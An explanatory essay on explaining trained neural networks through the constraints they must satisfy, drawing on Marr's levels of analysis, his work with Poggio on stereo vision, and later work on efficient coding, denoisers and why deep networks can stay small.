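# Explaining trained neural networks by the physical and informational constraints they must satisfy

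## What is there to explain about a trained network, and what are Marr's three levels?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that nobody chose by hand. Networks now write text, label photographs and play games, but the people who build them often cannot explain why a particular network does what it does. There are two broad kinds of explanation they can look for. A *mechanistic explanation* identifies the parts of the network, the operation each part performs, and how these operations together produce the behaviour. A *constraint explanation* uses facts about the data, the task and the available resources to derive a property that the network would have to have. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, developed the second approach in the 1970s to explain vision, and much of the vocabulary still comes from him.

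### Networks, weights and training

A network is made of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called the *weight* of that connection, adds up the results and passes on a single number, called its *activation*. In one common design, the activation is the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −4 that receives the inputs 3 and 1 computes 6 − 4 and passes on 2. Given 1 and 3, it computes 2 − 12, which is negative, so it passes on 0. Units are arranged in layers. Each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's activations are the network's output. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

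A new network starts with random weights, so its outputs are useless. To train it, its builders collect *training data*, which are examples of inputs paired with the desired outputs, and choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the data are text cut into tokens (words or parts of words). The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the directions that lower it, and repeats this over many examples. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020)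 describes this more abstractly, as a graph of calculations that turns data into an output and a method that computes the prediction errors and propagates them to update the parameters.

No one writes down how a neural network should do its task. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), engineers design the rules of training, specific behaviours emerge, and the result is a web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

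A trained network can be hard to explain even when nothing about it is secret. In October 2026 the French company Mistral AI released the weights of its largest language model, which has about a trillion parameters, according to *Mistral Large 4*, a report by the Austrian site news.at. Anyone with the right hardware can now run the model, record every activation and reproduce the arithmetic behind any word it outputs. About 52 billion of the parameters are active at each step, so a person checking one multiplication per second would need more than 1,600 years to follow a single step. The resulting list of products would not by itself explain the output.

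Even a network small enough for anyone to read can be hard to explain. Suppose someone trains a single unit with two weights on receipts from a shop. The inputs are the prices of two items, and the desired output is the bill. Training settles on the weights 1 and 1. These weights are the complete mechanism, and we can see from them that the unit adds the two prices, but not why training produced them. The reason is that the receipts reflect how the shop charges. If the shop had sold the second item in each purchase at half price, the same training would have produced 1 and 0.5.

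To explain why a network has its particular weights, we have to identify what about the data and the task gives those weights a low loss. It isn't enough to say that training lowered the loss, because that is true of every trained network and so can't explain why this one has weights of 1 and 1 where another has 1 and 0.5.

Large language models present both difficulties at once. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, write that computer scientists have created systems they do not understand. They add that outsiders can study only the behaviour of many leading models, because the companies keep the weights and training data private. Mechanistic research, which studies the inside of the models, has made some progress. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls this research indispensable but its results partial, because so far they cover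 processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make the models interesting.

### The cash register and the feather

Marr similarly thought that brain researchers focused too much on the properties of individual cells. In his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding a device that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

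At the top is the *computational level*: what function the device computes, and why that function suits its task. The cash register adds. Why does it add prices and not, for instance, multiply them? Marr's answer is that shoppers already accept certain rules about what a fair bill looks like:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
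2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund leaves a total of zero.

Multiplication satisfies the second and third rules, since it too ignores order and grouping. It fails the first because a loaf at 3 and nothing else would come to 3 × 0 = 0. It also fails the fourth because a purchase at 3 and a refund of −3 would come to −9 instead of 0.

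These four rules do not by themselves define addition, though Marr says it is a theorem that they do. They are the rules mathematicians use to define a commutative group, and other operations obey them too. A register that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root of the sum satisfies all four, yet it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. A fifth rule, that any number of items at a penny each cost that number of pence, excludes this register and makes addition follow for prices in whole pence. An item at 3 pence costs the same as a pile of three penny items, and an item at 4 pence the same as a pile of four. By the third rule, the two piles together cost the same as seven penny items, which is 7 pence. Marr's slip is easy to repair, but it shows that a list of constraints can seem to settle the answer while leaving others open.

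The *algorithmic level*, below the computational level, covers the representations the device uses and the steps by which it gets from input to output. A *representation* is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later processing can use. The cash register might hold prices as decimal numerals and add them from the right, carrying a digit when a column exceeds 9. It could also use binary, in which 37 is written as 100101. The choice matters because powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true of powers of two. The *implementational level*, at the bottom, covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors with quite different parts.

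The levels constrain one another only loosely. A device that adds could use many different algorithms, and each algorithm could run on many kinds of hardware. Marr still gave the top level priority. He argued that the computations behind perception depend more on the problem to be solved than on the hardware that solves it, so studying perception through neurons alone is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Understanding why feathers and wings are shaped as they are requires some knowledge of aerodynamics. Ku and colleagues extend the comparison to the level of algorithms: aerodynamics holds for all birds, but species flap and soar in different ways, which are different algorithms for the same problem.

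Not everyone accepts the ranking. Pillow (2024) objects that Marr unduly favours the computational level over the other two. Philosophers also disagree about what the computational level is. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, give the reading closest to Marr's cash register example. They insist that the level has two halves, the "what" and the "why", and that the "why" depends on facts about the device's surroundings.

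In a trained network, the implementational level is the weights and units, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps that those weights carry out, and the computational level is the function the network computes and why that function suits its task. Hamrick and Mohamed instead place the network itself at the implementational level, because they analyse whole learning systems, such as a program that learned to play Atari games. Critics had complained that this program did not really know what a "paddle" or a "ball" was, and the levels can distinguish different versions of that complaint. One version concerns the goal, since the program's task was to maximise the score, not to identify objects. Another concerns the kind of network, which may be a poor tool for representing separate objects. These versions call for different replies, so people who do not say which they mean will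 misunderstand each other.

Networks are easier to explain than brains in one respect, because people write down the loss, while nobody wrote down the purpose of vision. Ku and colleagues recommend starting from the loss, as the one thing about these systems that their builders understand well. This is sensible, but the loss alone explains little. In the shop example, the loss was the same with and without the half-price offer, and only the receipts differed. So an explanation at the computational level also needs the training data, and often some account of whatever produced the data.

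### Three kinds of constraint

A system's *environment* is whatever generates its inputs. An eye's environment is the physical world, and a trained network's is the data distribution, the whole population of possible examples from which the training data are sampled. A *constraint* is a fact about the environment, the task or the system's resources that rules out some of the functions the system could compute. Constraints come in three main kinds, which behave differently when conditions change.

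Some constraints are physical facts about the source of the inputs. Daylight on a white wall fades gradually with distance from the window, while the edge of a dark picture frame on the same wall is sharp. Edwin Land and John McCann proposed using this difference to separate the effects of lighting from those of surfaces. Their method filters out gradual changes in brightness, which leaves mostly changes due to the surfaces. Marr came to think that this was wrong as an account of human colour vision, but he kept it as a model of the kind of explanation he wanted, because it states the physical assumption that the method depends on. His own theory of how the brain gets depth from two eyes depends on similar facts. Such methods work only where the facts they assume hold, so Land and McCann's would mistake the edge of a sharp shadow for a change in the surface.

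Informational limits are limits on what anyone can infer from the inputs. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, can show a cube seen from above or from below, and most people find that it flips between the two as they look. Because the drawing leaves out depth, both cubes produce exactly the same lines, and no brain or program could tell from the lines alone which one it shows. Marr grants that part of the explanation of the flipping must be a neural circuit with two stable states, but he says few people would be satisfied with an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing has two equally plausible interpretations.

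Resource limits concern the system itself: its size, how its parts connect, and the precision with which it stores numbers. On a simple calculator that keeps only the eight digits it displays, dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the result by 3 gives 0.9999999. Anyone who knows about the eight-digit limit can predict this without opening the case. Marr notes that a brain has about ten thousand connections per nerve cell, because nerve fibres can grow in three dimensions, whereas a conventional computer has roughly one connection per logic gate. Many operations that a brain can do in parallel are therefore better done one after another on a computer. More generally, Marr (1976) wrote in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, that the problem determines the nature of the computation and the available hardware determines the mechanisms.

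All three kinds apply to a language model. Physical facts affect a model trained only on text indirectly, through what people write. Ice is cold, for example, so people who write about ice often mention the cold. Informational limits determine the lowest loss a model can reach. If half of all sentences that begin "The coin came up" continue with "heads" and half with "tails", any predictor does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, and its average loss on that word cannot fall below 0.69. Resource limits include the number of weights and the routes by which units can affect one another. Mistral Large 4, for instance, uses only four of its 128 specialised subnetworks, plus a shared one, at each step.

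Enlarging a network may overcome a limit on resources, but it won't help the network predict the coin. New data can change what a network can learn about ice without changing its size or the precision of its weights. An explanation that names the wrong kind of constraint will therefore lead to wrong predictions about the effects of enlarging the network or changing its data.

The value of such explanations for trained networks depends on three questions. The first is how to derive a definite property of a network from a fact about the environment. Five short rules were enough for the cash register, but nobody has written down such a list for English text. The second is what the result adds to a mechanistic explanation. The third is how to test it, since it is easy to look at a finished network and then think of constraints that make it seem inevitable.

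## How did Marr derive rules for interpreting images from facts about the world?

Marr's most detailed derivation concerns how two eyes can give a sense of depth. If you hold a finger in front of your nose and close one eye and then the other, the finger seems to jump sideways against the wall behind it. The difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images is its *disparity*. Disparity depends on distance, so the brain can use it to estimate how far away the object is.

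To measure disparity, the brain must first match items in the left image with items in the right image that come from the same object. Marr studied this *correspondence problem* with the physicist Tomaso Poggio. Marr and Poggio (1976) point out in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* that the problem would be easy if someone shone a spot of light on the object, because each eye could look for the spot, but normally there is no such spot.

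The brain can match the images from the two eyes without first recognising the objects in them. Bela Julesz, who studied vision at Bell Laboratories, showed this with pairs of pictures that each looked like random dots, with a patch of dots in one picture shifted sideways relative to the other. People who view one picture with each eye see the patch floating in front of the rest or behind it. Neither picture contains anything to recognise, so the brain must be able to match the dots themselves.

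In the simplest version of the problem, each eye's image contains four identical dots in a row. Any dot in the left image could match any dot in the right image, which gives 16 possible pairs. Only four are correct, and Marr and Poggio call the other 12 "false targets". The images alone don't show which pairs are correct.

### Two facts and two rules

Marr and Poggio looked for the missing information in the physical world. They started from two facts:

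1. A point on a surface has only one position at a time.
2. Matter holds together in separate objects, whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer.

They derived an *interpretation constraint* from each fact about the environment. This is a rule, justified by the fact, for choosing among possible readings of an ambiguous input. The first, *uniqueness*, is that each item in either image has at most one disparity. If an item comes from one spot on a surface, and that spot has one position, the item can have only one correct partner in the other image.

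The second rule, *continuity*, is that disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere in the image. Disparity depends on distance, which changes gradually across a smooth surface and jumps only at the boundaries of objects. Those boundaries take up little of the image, so disparity should jump in few places.

The derivation of uniqueness holds only if each item comes from a single physical thing. Marr and Poggio's counterexample is a goldfish in a bowl. A point in the image of the bowl can receive light from both the glass and the fish, so its brightness doesn't belong to either one alone. A sharp change in brightness is usually due to just one of the fish, the glass or a reflection, so it has a definite position. The rules therefore apply to edges and markings, not to the brightness of individual points.

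In the example with four dots, we can count the interpretations that each rule leaves. Suppose the dots are evenly spaced and numbered 1 to 4 from left to right in each eye's image. A pair's disparity is the difference between its two numbers, and an interpretation is any set of the 16 possible pairs.

| Requirements | Interpretations left |
|---|---|
| None | 65,536 |
| Uniqueness | 209 |
| Uniqueness, and every dot has a partner | 24 |
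| Uniqueness, every dot has a partner, and all disparities are equal | 1 |

The one remaining interpretation pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on, and we see four dots side by side at the same distance. One of the 23 rejected interpretations pairs the dots in reverse order, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, which would put them in a line running away from the viewer. Marr notes that this interpretation seems just as valid, yet people never see it. Requiring equal disparities is stricter than requiring continuity, which allows gradual change. But even if we let neighbouring dots differ in disparity by as much as one dot spacing, only the same interpretation remains.

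The requirement that every dot has a partner is separate from the two rules, and it is often false. Next to the edge of a nearby object, one eye sees a strip of background that the object hides from the other eye, so dots in that strip have no partner. Without this requirement, uniqueness and equal disparity allow 38 interpretations, most of which leave dots unmatched. Choosing the interpretation with the most pairs again gives the right answer.

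The correct matching obeys Marr's rules because the rules follow from facts about surfaces. Marr knew he also had to show that every other matching breaks them, so he considered a white surface covered with random black dots. If one position in ten has a dot, 1,000 positions yield about 100 matches at the correct disparity, because every dot has a match. At a wrong disparity, a match occurs only where two unrelated dots happen to coincide, which is one position in a hundred, or about 10 matches. The correct disparity therefore stands out as long as the surface stays close to one disparity over an area large enough to count matches in, which continuity guarantees.

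### One derivation, two algorithms

Nothing so far specifies how a brain or a computer should find the matching. Marr and Poggio's first method was a network with one cell for each possible pair. The network starts with a cell switched on for every pair that could match, false targets included, and then updates all the cells repeatedly by the rule

$$C_{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{S} C - \varepsilon \sum_{O} C + C_{\text{start}}\Big).$$

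Here $C$ is 1 for a cell that is on and 0 for one that is off. The first sum counts the active cells nearby that have the same disparity, and the second counts the active rivals, which would give one of the same two dots a different partner. $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the second sum, $C_{\text{start}}$ is the cell's starting value, and $\sigma$ turns the cell on if the total passes a threshold. Support from neighbours implements continuity, and competition between rivals implements uniqueness. Marr and Poggio showed that the network settles into a stable state on random-dot pictures for a fairly wide range of settings and finds the hidden shapes.

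Three years later, Marr and Poggio abandoned this method as an account of human vision but kept both rules almost word for word. *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (Marr and Poggio, 1979) lists findings that networks of this kind did not explain. For example, some people still see depth when one of the two pictures is 15% larger than the other, and people tolerate severe blurring of one picture. Also, no one had shown that such a network worked on natural images.

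Their new method begins with blurred versions of the two images. Edges lie far apart in a heavily blurred image, so false targets are rare. If the true disparity lies between $-w/2$ and $w/2$, where $w$ is the width of the central part of the blurring filter, a search of that range finds only the correct match about 95% of the time. These rough matches guide eye movements that bring finer detail within range, and a memory stores the depths found so far. The method does not need prolonged competition between cells, though the brain might still use it.

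Evidence against the first network therefore did not count against the uniqueness and continuity constraints. An explanation based on constraints can hold even if the first mechanism proposed for it fails. This is an advantage if the constraints are right, but it also means that we may learn little about them by testing a mechanism.

### Finding edges

Marr and Ellen Hildreth used similar reasoning to derive a method for finding edges, which stereo matching uses as input. Sharp changes of brightness in an image come from changes in a surface's depth, orientation or colour, or in the lighting. These changes happen at particular places and at very different scales. A cat's coat, for example, has fine detail from single hairs and coarse detail from stripes. A method for finding edges should therefore locate each change and be adjustable to different scales.

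A row of brightness values that crosses an edge might be 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The differences between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, which peak in the middle of the edge. The differences between those differences are 2, 4, −4, −2. They change from positive to negative where the first differences peak, and Marr calls this a *zero-crossing*. A program can therefore find edges by looking for changes of sign.

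In a full image, Marr and Hildreth's method finds the zero-crossings of

$$\nabla^2 G * I.$$

$I$ is the brightness at each point in the image. $G$ is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve. Applying it to the image (the operation written $*$) replaces each brightness with a weighted average of the values around it. A wide Gaussian blurs away the hairs and leaves the stripes. The *Laplacian*, $\nabla^2$, adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Second derivatives are the continuous version of the differences between differences.

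Physical facts dictate only part of this formula. They explain why the method measures changes in brightness and why it works at several scales. Marr chose the Gaussian because it keeps the location and scale of a change as definite as possible at the same time. He chose the Laplacian largely to reduce computation, since it responds equally to edges at all angles and the method doesn't have to measure each direction separately. This choice reflects a resource constraint, and a system with more computing power could do without the Laplacian.

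Marr also insisted that a zero-crossing is only a fact about the image, and that calling it an edge in the world needs further argument. He argued that a physical change at a definite place should usually produce zero-crossings at the same position in filters of neighbouring sizes. When zero-crossings coincide in this way, they probably have a single physical cause. This inference can fail, for instance when the edge of a shadow falls exactly along a change in a surface's colour, because the zero-crossings may look the same as they would for one cause.

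### Seeing shape from movement

Shimon Ullman, a student and colleague of Marr's, applied the same approach to moving objects. A film of dots on a turning object is flat, so infinitely many arrangements of dots moving in space could have produced it. Ullman assumed that the object is rigid, which means that the distances between its points stay the same. He proved that three different views of four points that don't all lie in one plane then determine the points' arrangement in space, except that the arrangement can't be told apart from its mirror image in depth. The proof assumes views without perspective, in which distant things look no smaller than near ones.

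Counting unknowns and equations shows roughly why three views are enough. If we measure all positions from one of the four points, the first view leaves three unknowns, which are the depths of the other three points. Each of the two later views adds three more, because it takes three numbers to describe how the object has turned, so there are nine unknowns in total. The later views each give a horizontal and a vertical position for the three points, which makes 12 equations for the nine unknowns.

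The three spare equations provide a check on the assumption that the object is rigid. Points that move independently will almost never satisfy all 12 equations by accident, so if a rigid arrangement fits the film, the object is very probably rigid. The mirror-image ambiguity is an informational limit, like the Necker cube's.

As with stereo, the proof does not show what people's brains do. Marr thought that solving these equations directly was biologically implausible, since the method would fail if the measurements had small errors or the object bent slightly. Human vision copes with much larger deviations. Gunnar Johansson filmed people walking in the dark with lights on their joints, and viewers quickly recognised a person walking. Ullman's theorem cannot explain this, because it needs four points on a rigid object. A body is not rigid as a whole, and a rigid part such as a shin has only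 two lights, one at each end. People must be using something else, perhaps a weaker form of rigidity combined with knowledge of how bodies move.

### What people see when a rule fails

If human vision relies on these rules, scenes that break them should cause predictable mistakes. In 1980, Johannes Krol and Wim van de Grind described one such mistake, the double-nail illusion. Two upright nails stand straight ahead of the viewer, one behind the other. Each eye sees them side by side, because it looks past the front nail at an angle. The correct match is between the left-hand nail in one eye and the right-hand nail in the other, which gives the two nails quite different disparities. If the visual system instead matches left with left and right with right, the disparities are equal. People often see the result of this false match, which is two nails next to each other at the same distance.

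Continuity predicts this mistake, but so does a simpler preference for small disparities. An experiment by Julesz and J. J. Chang is better evidence for continuity. They made random-dot pictures that could be matched in several ways, and people usually saw the match with the smallest disparity. When Julesz and Chang gave 6% of the dots an unambiguous match at another disparity, people tended to see the ambiguous dots around them at that disparity too. A rule that favours similar disparities for neighbouring dots can explain this, unlike a preference for small disparities.

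The evidence on uniqueness is less favourable. In *Panum's limiting case*, one eye sees two lines and the other sees only one, and viewers see two lines at different depths. The single line apparently matches both of the others. Oliver Braddick extended this to pictures in which every dot in one image had two possible matches in the other. Viewers saw two planes, one behind the other.

This is consistent with a surface point having only one position. One line can hide behind another from the left eye while the right eye sees both, and each line is still in one place. The assumption that one item in an image comes from one thing in the world is false. The rule should therefore be weakened to require that a match be unique from at least one eye's side, rather than from both. Marr and Poggio's 1979 method already accepts any match that is unique when the search starts from one of the eyes, so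 it gives the single line two partners, as people do.

The same method does check continuity. If the surface is within range, nearly all the edges in one image match edges in the other, but if it is out of range, only about 70% match, by chance. Marr suggested that we never evolved a similar check on uniqueness because real surfaces almost never produce pictures like Braddick's. Some assumptions can't be checked from the available input. The Ames room has slanting walls but looks rectangular through a peephole, so a person in one corner looks like a giant beside a person in another. A viewer with one eye at the hole can't test whether the corners are square.

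Transparent surfaces cause problems for both uniqueness and continuity. According to *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited*, the case for uniqueness depends on surfaces generally being opaque. For continuity, the problem arises when, for example, black dots are painted on two panes of glass, one behind the other. Neighbouring dots in the image may lie on different panes, so disparity jumps back and forth throughout the picture, yet people can see both panes. For such scenes, continuity has to apply along each surface rather than across the image.

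In 1980, Peter Burt and Julesz measured how much disparity can change between neighbouring points before people stop seeing each point as single. They found that the limit depends on the *disparity gradient*, which is the difference between two points' disparities divided by their average distance apart in the two eyes' images. When the gradient exceeds about 1, people no longer see each point as single. For example, if two dots are 3 mm apart in one picture and 1 mm apart in the other, their disparities differ by 2 mm and their average distance apart is 2 mm, so the gradient is 1.

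The gradient limit is more precise and more permissive than the continuity rule. It allows steep slopes, as well as jumps in depth between points that are far enough apart. It also fits the double-nail illusion, since the average distance between the nails is zero in the correct matching, which makes the gradient infinite. But in Panum's limiting case the gradient is exactly 2 and people still see depth, so the limit can't apply to every perception of depth.

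The limit also doesn't follow from the facts that Marr and Poggio started with. Two points on an opaque surface that both eyes can see always appear in the same left-to-right order, but this guarantees only that the gradient is below 2. To explain why the human limit is nearer 1, we would also need to know how often real surfaces are steep enough to exceed it. A stricter limit eliminates more false matches but causes more scenes to be misinterpreted. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* suggests that the best balance may vary between species and situations.

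### The "what" and the "why"

Shagrir and Bechtel divide the computational level into two halves and apply both to stereo vision. The "what" half is a pairing of items that obeys uniqueness and continuity.

To show how the "why" depends on the environment, they ask us to imagine a world in which almost every surface is covered in spikes. Disparity would change abruptly nearly everywhere. A pairing that obeyed continuity might not exist, and if it did, we would have no reason to expect it to be correct. A creature with our eyes and brain could carry out the same steps we do and still fail to see depth. Any explanation of why those steps let us see depth therefore has to mention that surfaces in our world are mostly smooth.

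Shagrir and Bechtel say that a fact about the environment can be used in discovery, to suggest which function to look for, and in explanation, to show why that function works. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) illustrates both uses with the part of the brainstem that controls eye position. It receives signals about how fast the eyes should move and sends out signals about where they should point. An eye that turns at 100 degrees per second for a tenth of a second moves 10 degrees. In general, the change in position is the integral of velocity over time.

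Recordings had shown that the cells receive velocity signals and send out position signals. Because position is the integral of velocity, researchers inferred that the cells must compute an integral. This relation also explains why the eyes end up in the right place, which they would not do if the cells multiplied or factorised their inputs. Bechtel and Shagrir think that calculations in the brain generally have roughly the same mathematical form as some relation in the world. Edge detection fits this pattern, because taking derivatives picks out sharp changes in brightness, and these often occur at the boundaries of objects.

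In the eye-movement case, the relevant fact is elementary physics. Marr tended to treat the facts behind vision as equally obvious, and Poggio wrote in 1981 that general knowledge about the physical world was enough. Shagrir and Bechtel object that researchers often have to discover the relevant facts by experiment. Many of their examples come from followers of the psychologist James Gibson, who studied what information light carries to an animal as it moves about. William Warren and Suzanne Whang varied the width of doorways and showed that what people see carries information about whether they can walk straight through or have to turn sideways. They had to consider the walker's size as well as the door's shape to find this out.

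Researchers can even be wrong about what the task is. Marr treated vision as constructing a description of objects and their shapes. After his death, studies of the brain found two main pathways for visual information, one of which identifies objects. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale argued that the other guides actions such as reaching. The two pathways are connected, but recognising a cup and picking it up require different information. Facts that explain how we recognise the cup's shape may therefore leave out information we need to pick it up, such as where it is relative to the body.

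## What must be assumed to carry this reasoning over to trained networks?

Marr worked out which functions would suit a visual system in our world, and left the question of whether brains compute them to experiment. We can infer more about a trained network because we know its weights were trained to lower a loss. If only certain networks can reach a low loss, and training reaches a low loss, the trained network must be one of them.

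### The general argument

Let D be the environment and let L be the expected loss, which is the average loss over all the examples that D could produce. Let F be the class of networks that training could produce by changing the weights. A *near-minimiser* is a network in F whose expected loss is close to the lowest in F. The argument is then:

1. Every near-minimiser in F has property P.
2. Training reaches a near-minimiser.
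3. So the trained network has P.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but we can be wrong about the data, the loss, the class of networks or the training.

| | What we assume | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Our description of D is true of the examples the network learned from | The sample is small or unusual, or D contains a useful regularity that we left out |
| Loss | L is what training really lowers | The builders add a penalty, or the training method favours some weights in a way that L omits |
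| Class | We know what F contains | F contains a good solution without P that nobody thought of, or F lacks the solution we derived |
| Training | Training ends near the lowest loss in F | Training stops early or gets stuck |

A very small network can illustrate all four. A *denoiser* estimates a signal from a noisy measurement. Suppose the signal follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and the measurement adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The network has a single weight $a$, which multiplies the measurement. Its expected squared error is

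$$4(1-a)^2 + a^2 = 0.8 + 5(a-0.8)^2.$$

On the left, the first term is the part of the signal the network loses, and the second is the noise it lets through. The error is lowest when $a$ is 0.8. If the signal's variance is 1 instead of 4, the error becomes $(1-a)^2 + a^2$, which is lowest when $a$ is 0.5. As with the half-price offer in the shop, changing only the environment changes the weight we should expect.

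The formula also constrains a network that is only close to the best. If its error is within 0.05 of the minimum, its weight must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. If its error is below 1, its weight must be less than 1. Predicting that the network shrinks its input is therefore safer than predicting that it multiplies its input by 0.8.

Now suppose that one of the assumptions is false:

- If we train the network on the strong signal and then use it on the weak one, it still multiplies by 0.8. Its error is 0.68, although 0.5 was possible. The explanation has to refer to the environment in which the network was trained.
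- If the signal is always either 2 or −2, with equal probability, its variance is still 4 and the best single weight is still 0.8. But a larger network could do better by answering close to 2 whenever the measurement is clearly positive and close to −2 whenever it is clearly negative. With the Gaussian signal, no larger network could improve on multiplying by 0.8.
- If the builders add a penalty of $3a^2$ to discourage large weights, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5.
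- If training starts from a weight of 0 and changes it by 0.01 times the slope of the error at each step, the weight after ten steps is only 0.52.

A weight of about 0.5 could come from a weak signal, a penalty or unfinished training, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

Predictions about the inside of a network need stronger assumptions than predictions about its outputs. Suppose the measurement passes through two weights in a row. Only their product affects the output, so 0.8 and 1 give the same output as 0.4 and 2. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) note in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that many arrangements of weights in linear networks compute the same function, but a penalty on large weights makes the arrangement depend on the function. In this example, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights is lowest when the two weights are equal in size.

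If only some near-minimisers have P, the argument fails unless we also assume that training favours those. A network's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Whittington and Dorrell think a bias towards simple solutions is probably why trained networks often resemble brains, but they say this bias is poorly understood.

### Efficient codes

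Neuroscientists were deriving properties of cells from an environment and a quantity to minimise long before anyone could train large networks. In 1961, the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses recode their signals to remove redundancy, so that nerves can carry the same information with fewer impulses. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness. A row of receptors that reads 50, 51, 51, 52 would need much less activity to send 50 followed by the differences 1, 0, 1 than to send all four numbers. Many cells in the retina similarly respond to the difference between the light at one spot and the light around it.

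Marr explained the same kind of cell as the first stage of finding edges. The two explanations assume different purposes but predict nearly the same response, so we can't tell which is right from finding such cells in the retina.

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network to describe small patches of natural photographs. Each unit had a pattern, and the network rebuilt a patch by adding these patterns together in different amounts. Training lowered

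$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} (\text{patch} - \text{rebuilt patch})^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $S$ is a penalty on activity and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The patterns that emerged were short stripes at various angles. Cells in V1, the first area of the cortex that processes vision, respond to similar patterns. This makes sense if photographs contain many edges, because one active unit with an edge-shaped pattern can replace many units that each describe a single point. The penalty is essential. If a network only has to rebuild the patches accurately, many other sets of patterns do equally well.

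Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, use this result as an early example of explaining a system by its constraints. They also report that it only partly explains V1, because deep networks trained to recognise objects predict the activity of V1 cells more accurately than Olshausen and Field's network does. They conclude that V1 has to supply what later stages need to recognise objects, a constraint the 1996 network did not include.

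Limits on resources can determine what single units represent. Take two independent quantities, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two units whose activity can't be negative. If each unit represents one quantity, it has to add 1 to stay non-negative, and the two units' average squared activities add up to 2.67. If instead one unit represents the sum and the other the difference, scaled to have the same spread, each has to add 1.41 and the total is 4.67. Saving energy, measured here by squared activity, therefore favours one unit per quantity. This depends on the data, because both schemes would use the same energy if the pairs of values filled a disc instead of a square. Whittington and Dorrell report that separate units emerge only when the distribution of inputs is square enough.

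They also discuss an experiment by Devon Jarvis and colleagues in which a small change to the data changed a network's algorithm. Four points lie at the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same label, so no straight line separates the labels. A third coordinate separates them by a distance Δ. When Δ was large, the network used this coordinate and needed only two units. When Δ was small, it used one unit for each point. Jarvis and colleagues explained the switch as a race between two solutions that the network learns at different speeds. Whittington and Dorrell derived the same switch from the energy each solution uses. As with the denoiser's weight of 0.5, assumptions about training and about energy use lead to the same prediction.

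### Why small networks can be enough

A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels can take $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms. Listing a separate probability that each one shows a cat would require far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with a few million weights recognise cats quite well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that physics partly explains this success.

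A source of data can be described by its *surprisal*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of a given input. Surprisal corresponds to energy in statistical physics, and the formulas for energy in physics tend to be simple in three ways. They are of low order, meaning they multiply only a few variables together, typically two to four. They are local, because things directly affect only what is next to them. They are often symmetric, so the same formula applies at every place or time.

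Lin and colleagues apply this to a recording of air pressure at $n$ successive moments. If no term multiplies more than two pressures together, the formula has $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ coefficients. If only pressures at neighbouring moments interact, $2n$ remain, and if the same rule also holds at every moment, 3 remain. For a recording of 1,000 moments, the number falls from 501,501 to 2,000 and then to 3. The last two counts leave out terms that contain a single pressure by itself. Including them would give $3n$ and 4, which does not affect the argument.

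Networks can compute such formulas cheaply because they can multiply cheaply. Lin and colleagues build a multiplier from four units. Let $\sigma$ be almost any smooth function that the units apply to their inputs, and let $s(t) = \sigma(t) + \sigma(-t)$, which takes two units to compute. For small $u$ and $v$,

$$uv \approx \frac{s(u+v) - s(u-v)}{4\,\sigma''(0)},$$

where $\sigma''(0)$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$ at zero. The formula uses $s$ twice, which accounts for the four units. With the common choice $\sigma(t) = \ln(1+e^t)$, inputs of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.0594, and the exact product is 0.06.

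Depth can also reduce the number of units a network needs. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single layer between input and output needs at least $2^n$ units to multiply $n$ numbers, which is 1,024 units for ten numbers. A deeper network can multiply the ten numbers two at a time, using nine multiplications and about 36 units, plus a few to carry numbers forward. Lin and colleagues also argue that much real data comes from a sequence of simple steps, which a deep network can undo one by one. For example, an animal's species affects its shape, and its shape affects the photograph.

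These results make it plausible that F contains a small network with a low loss, but they don't show that all low-loss networks resemble it or that training will find it. Lin and colleagues set aside the question of how networks learn. They warn that a network trained on data that follow a simple formula may not reproduce that formula, so its weights may not reveal whether the formula was simple. They add that the simplicity can disappear if some variables are missing from the data or if we observe only complicated functions of the variables.

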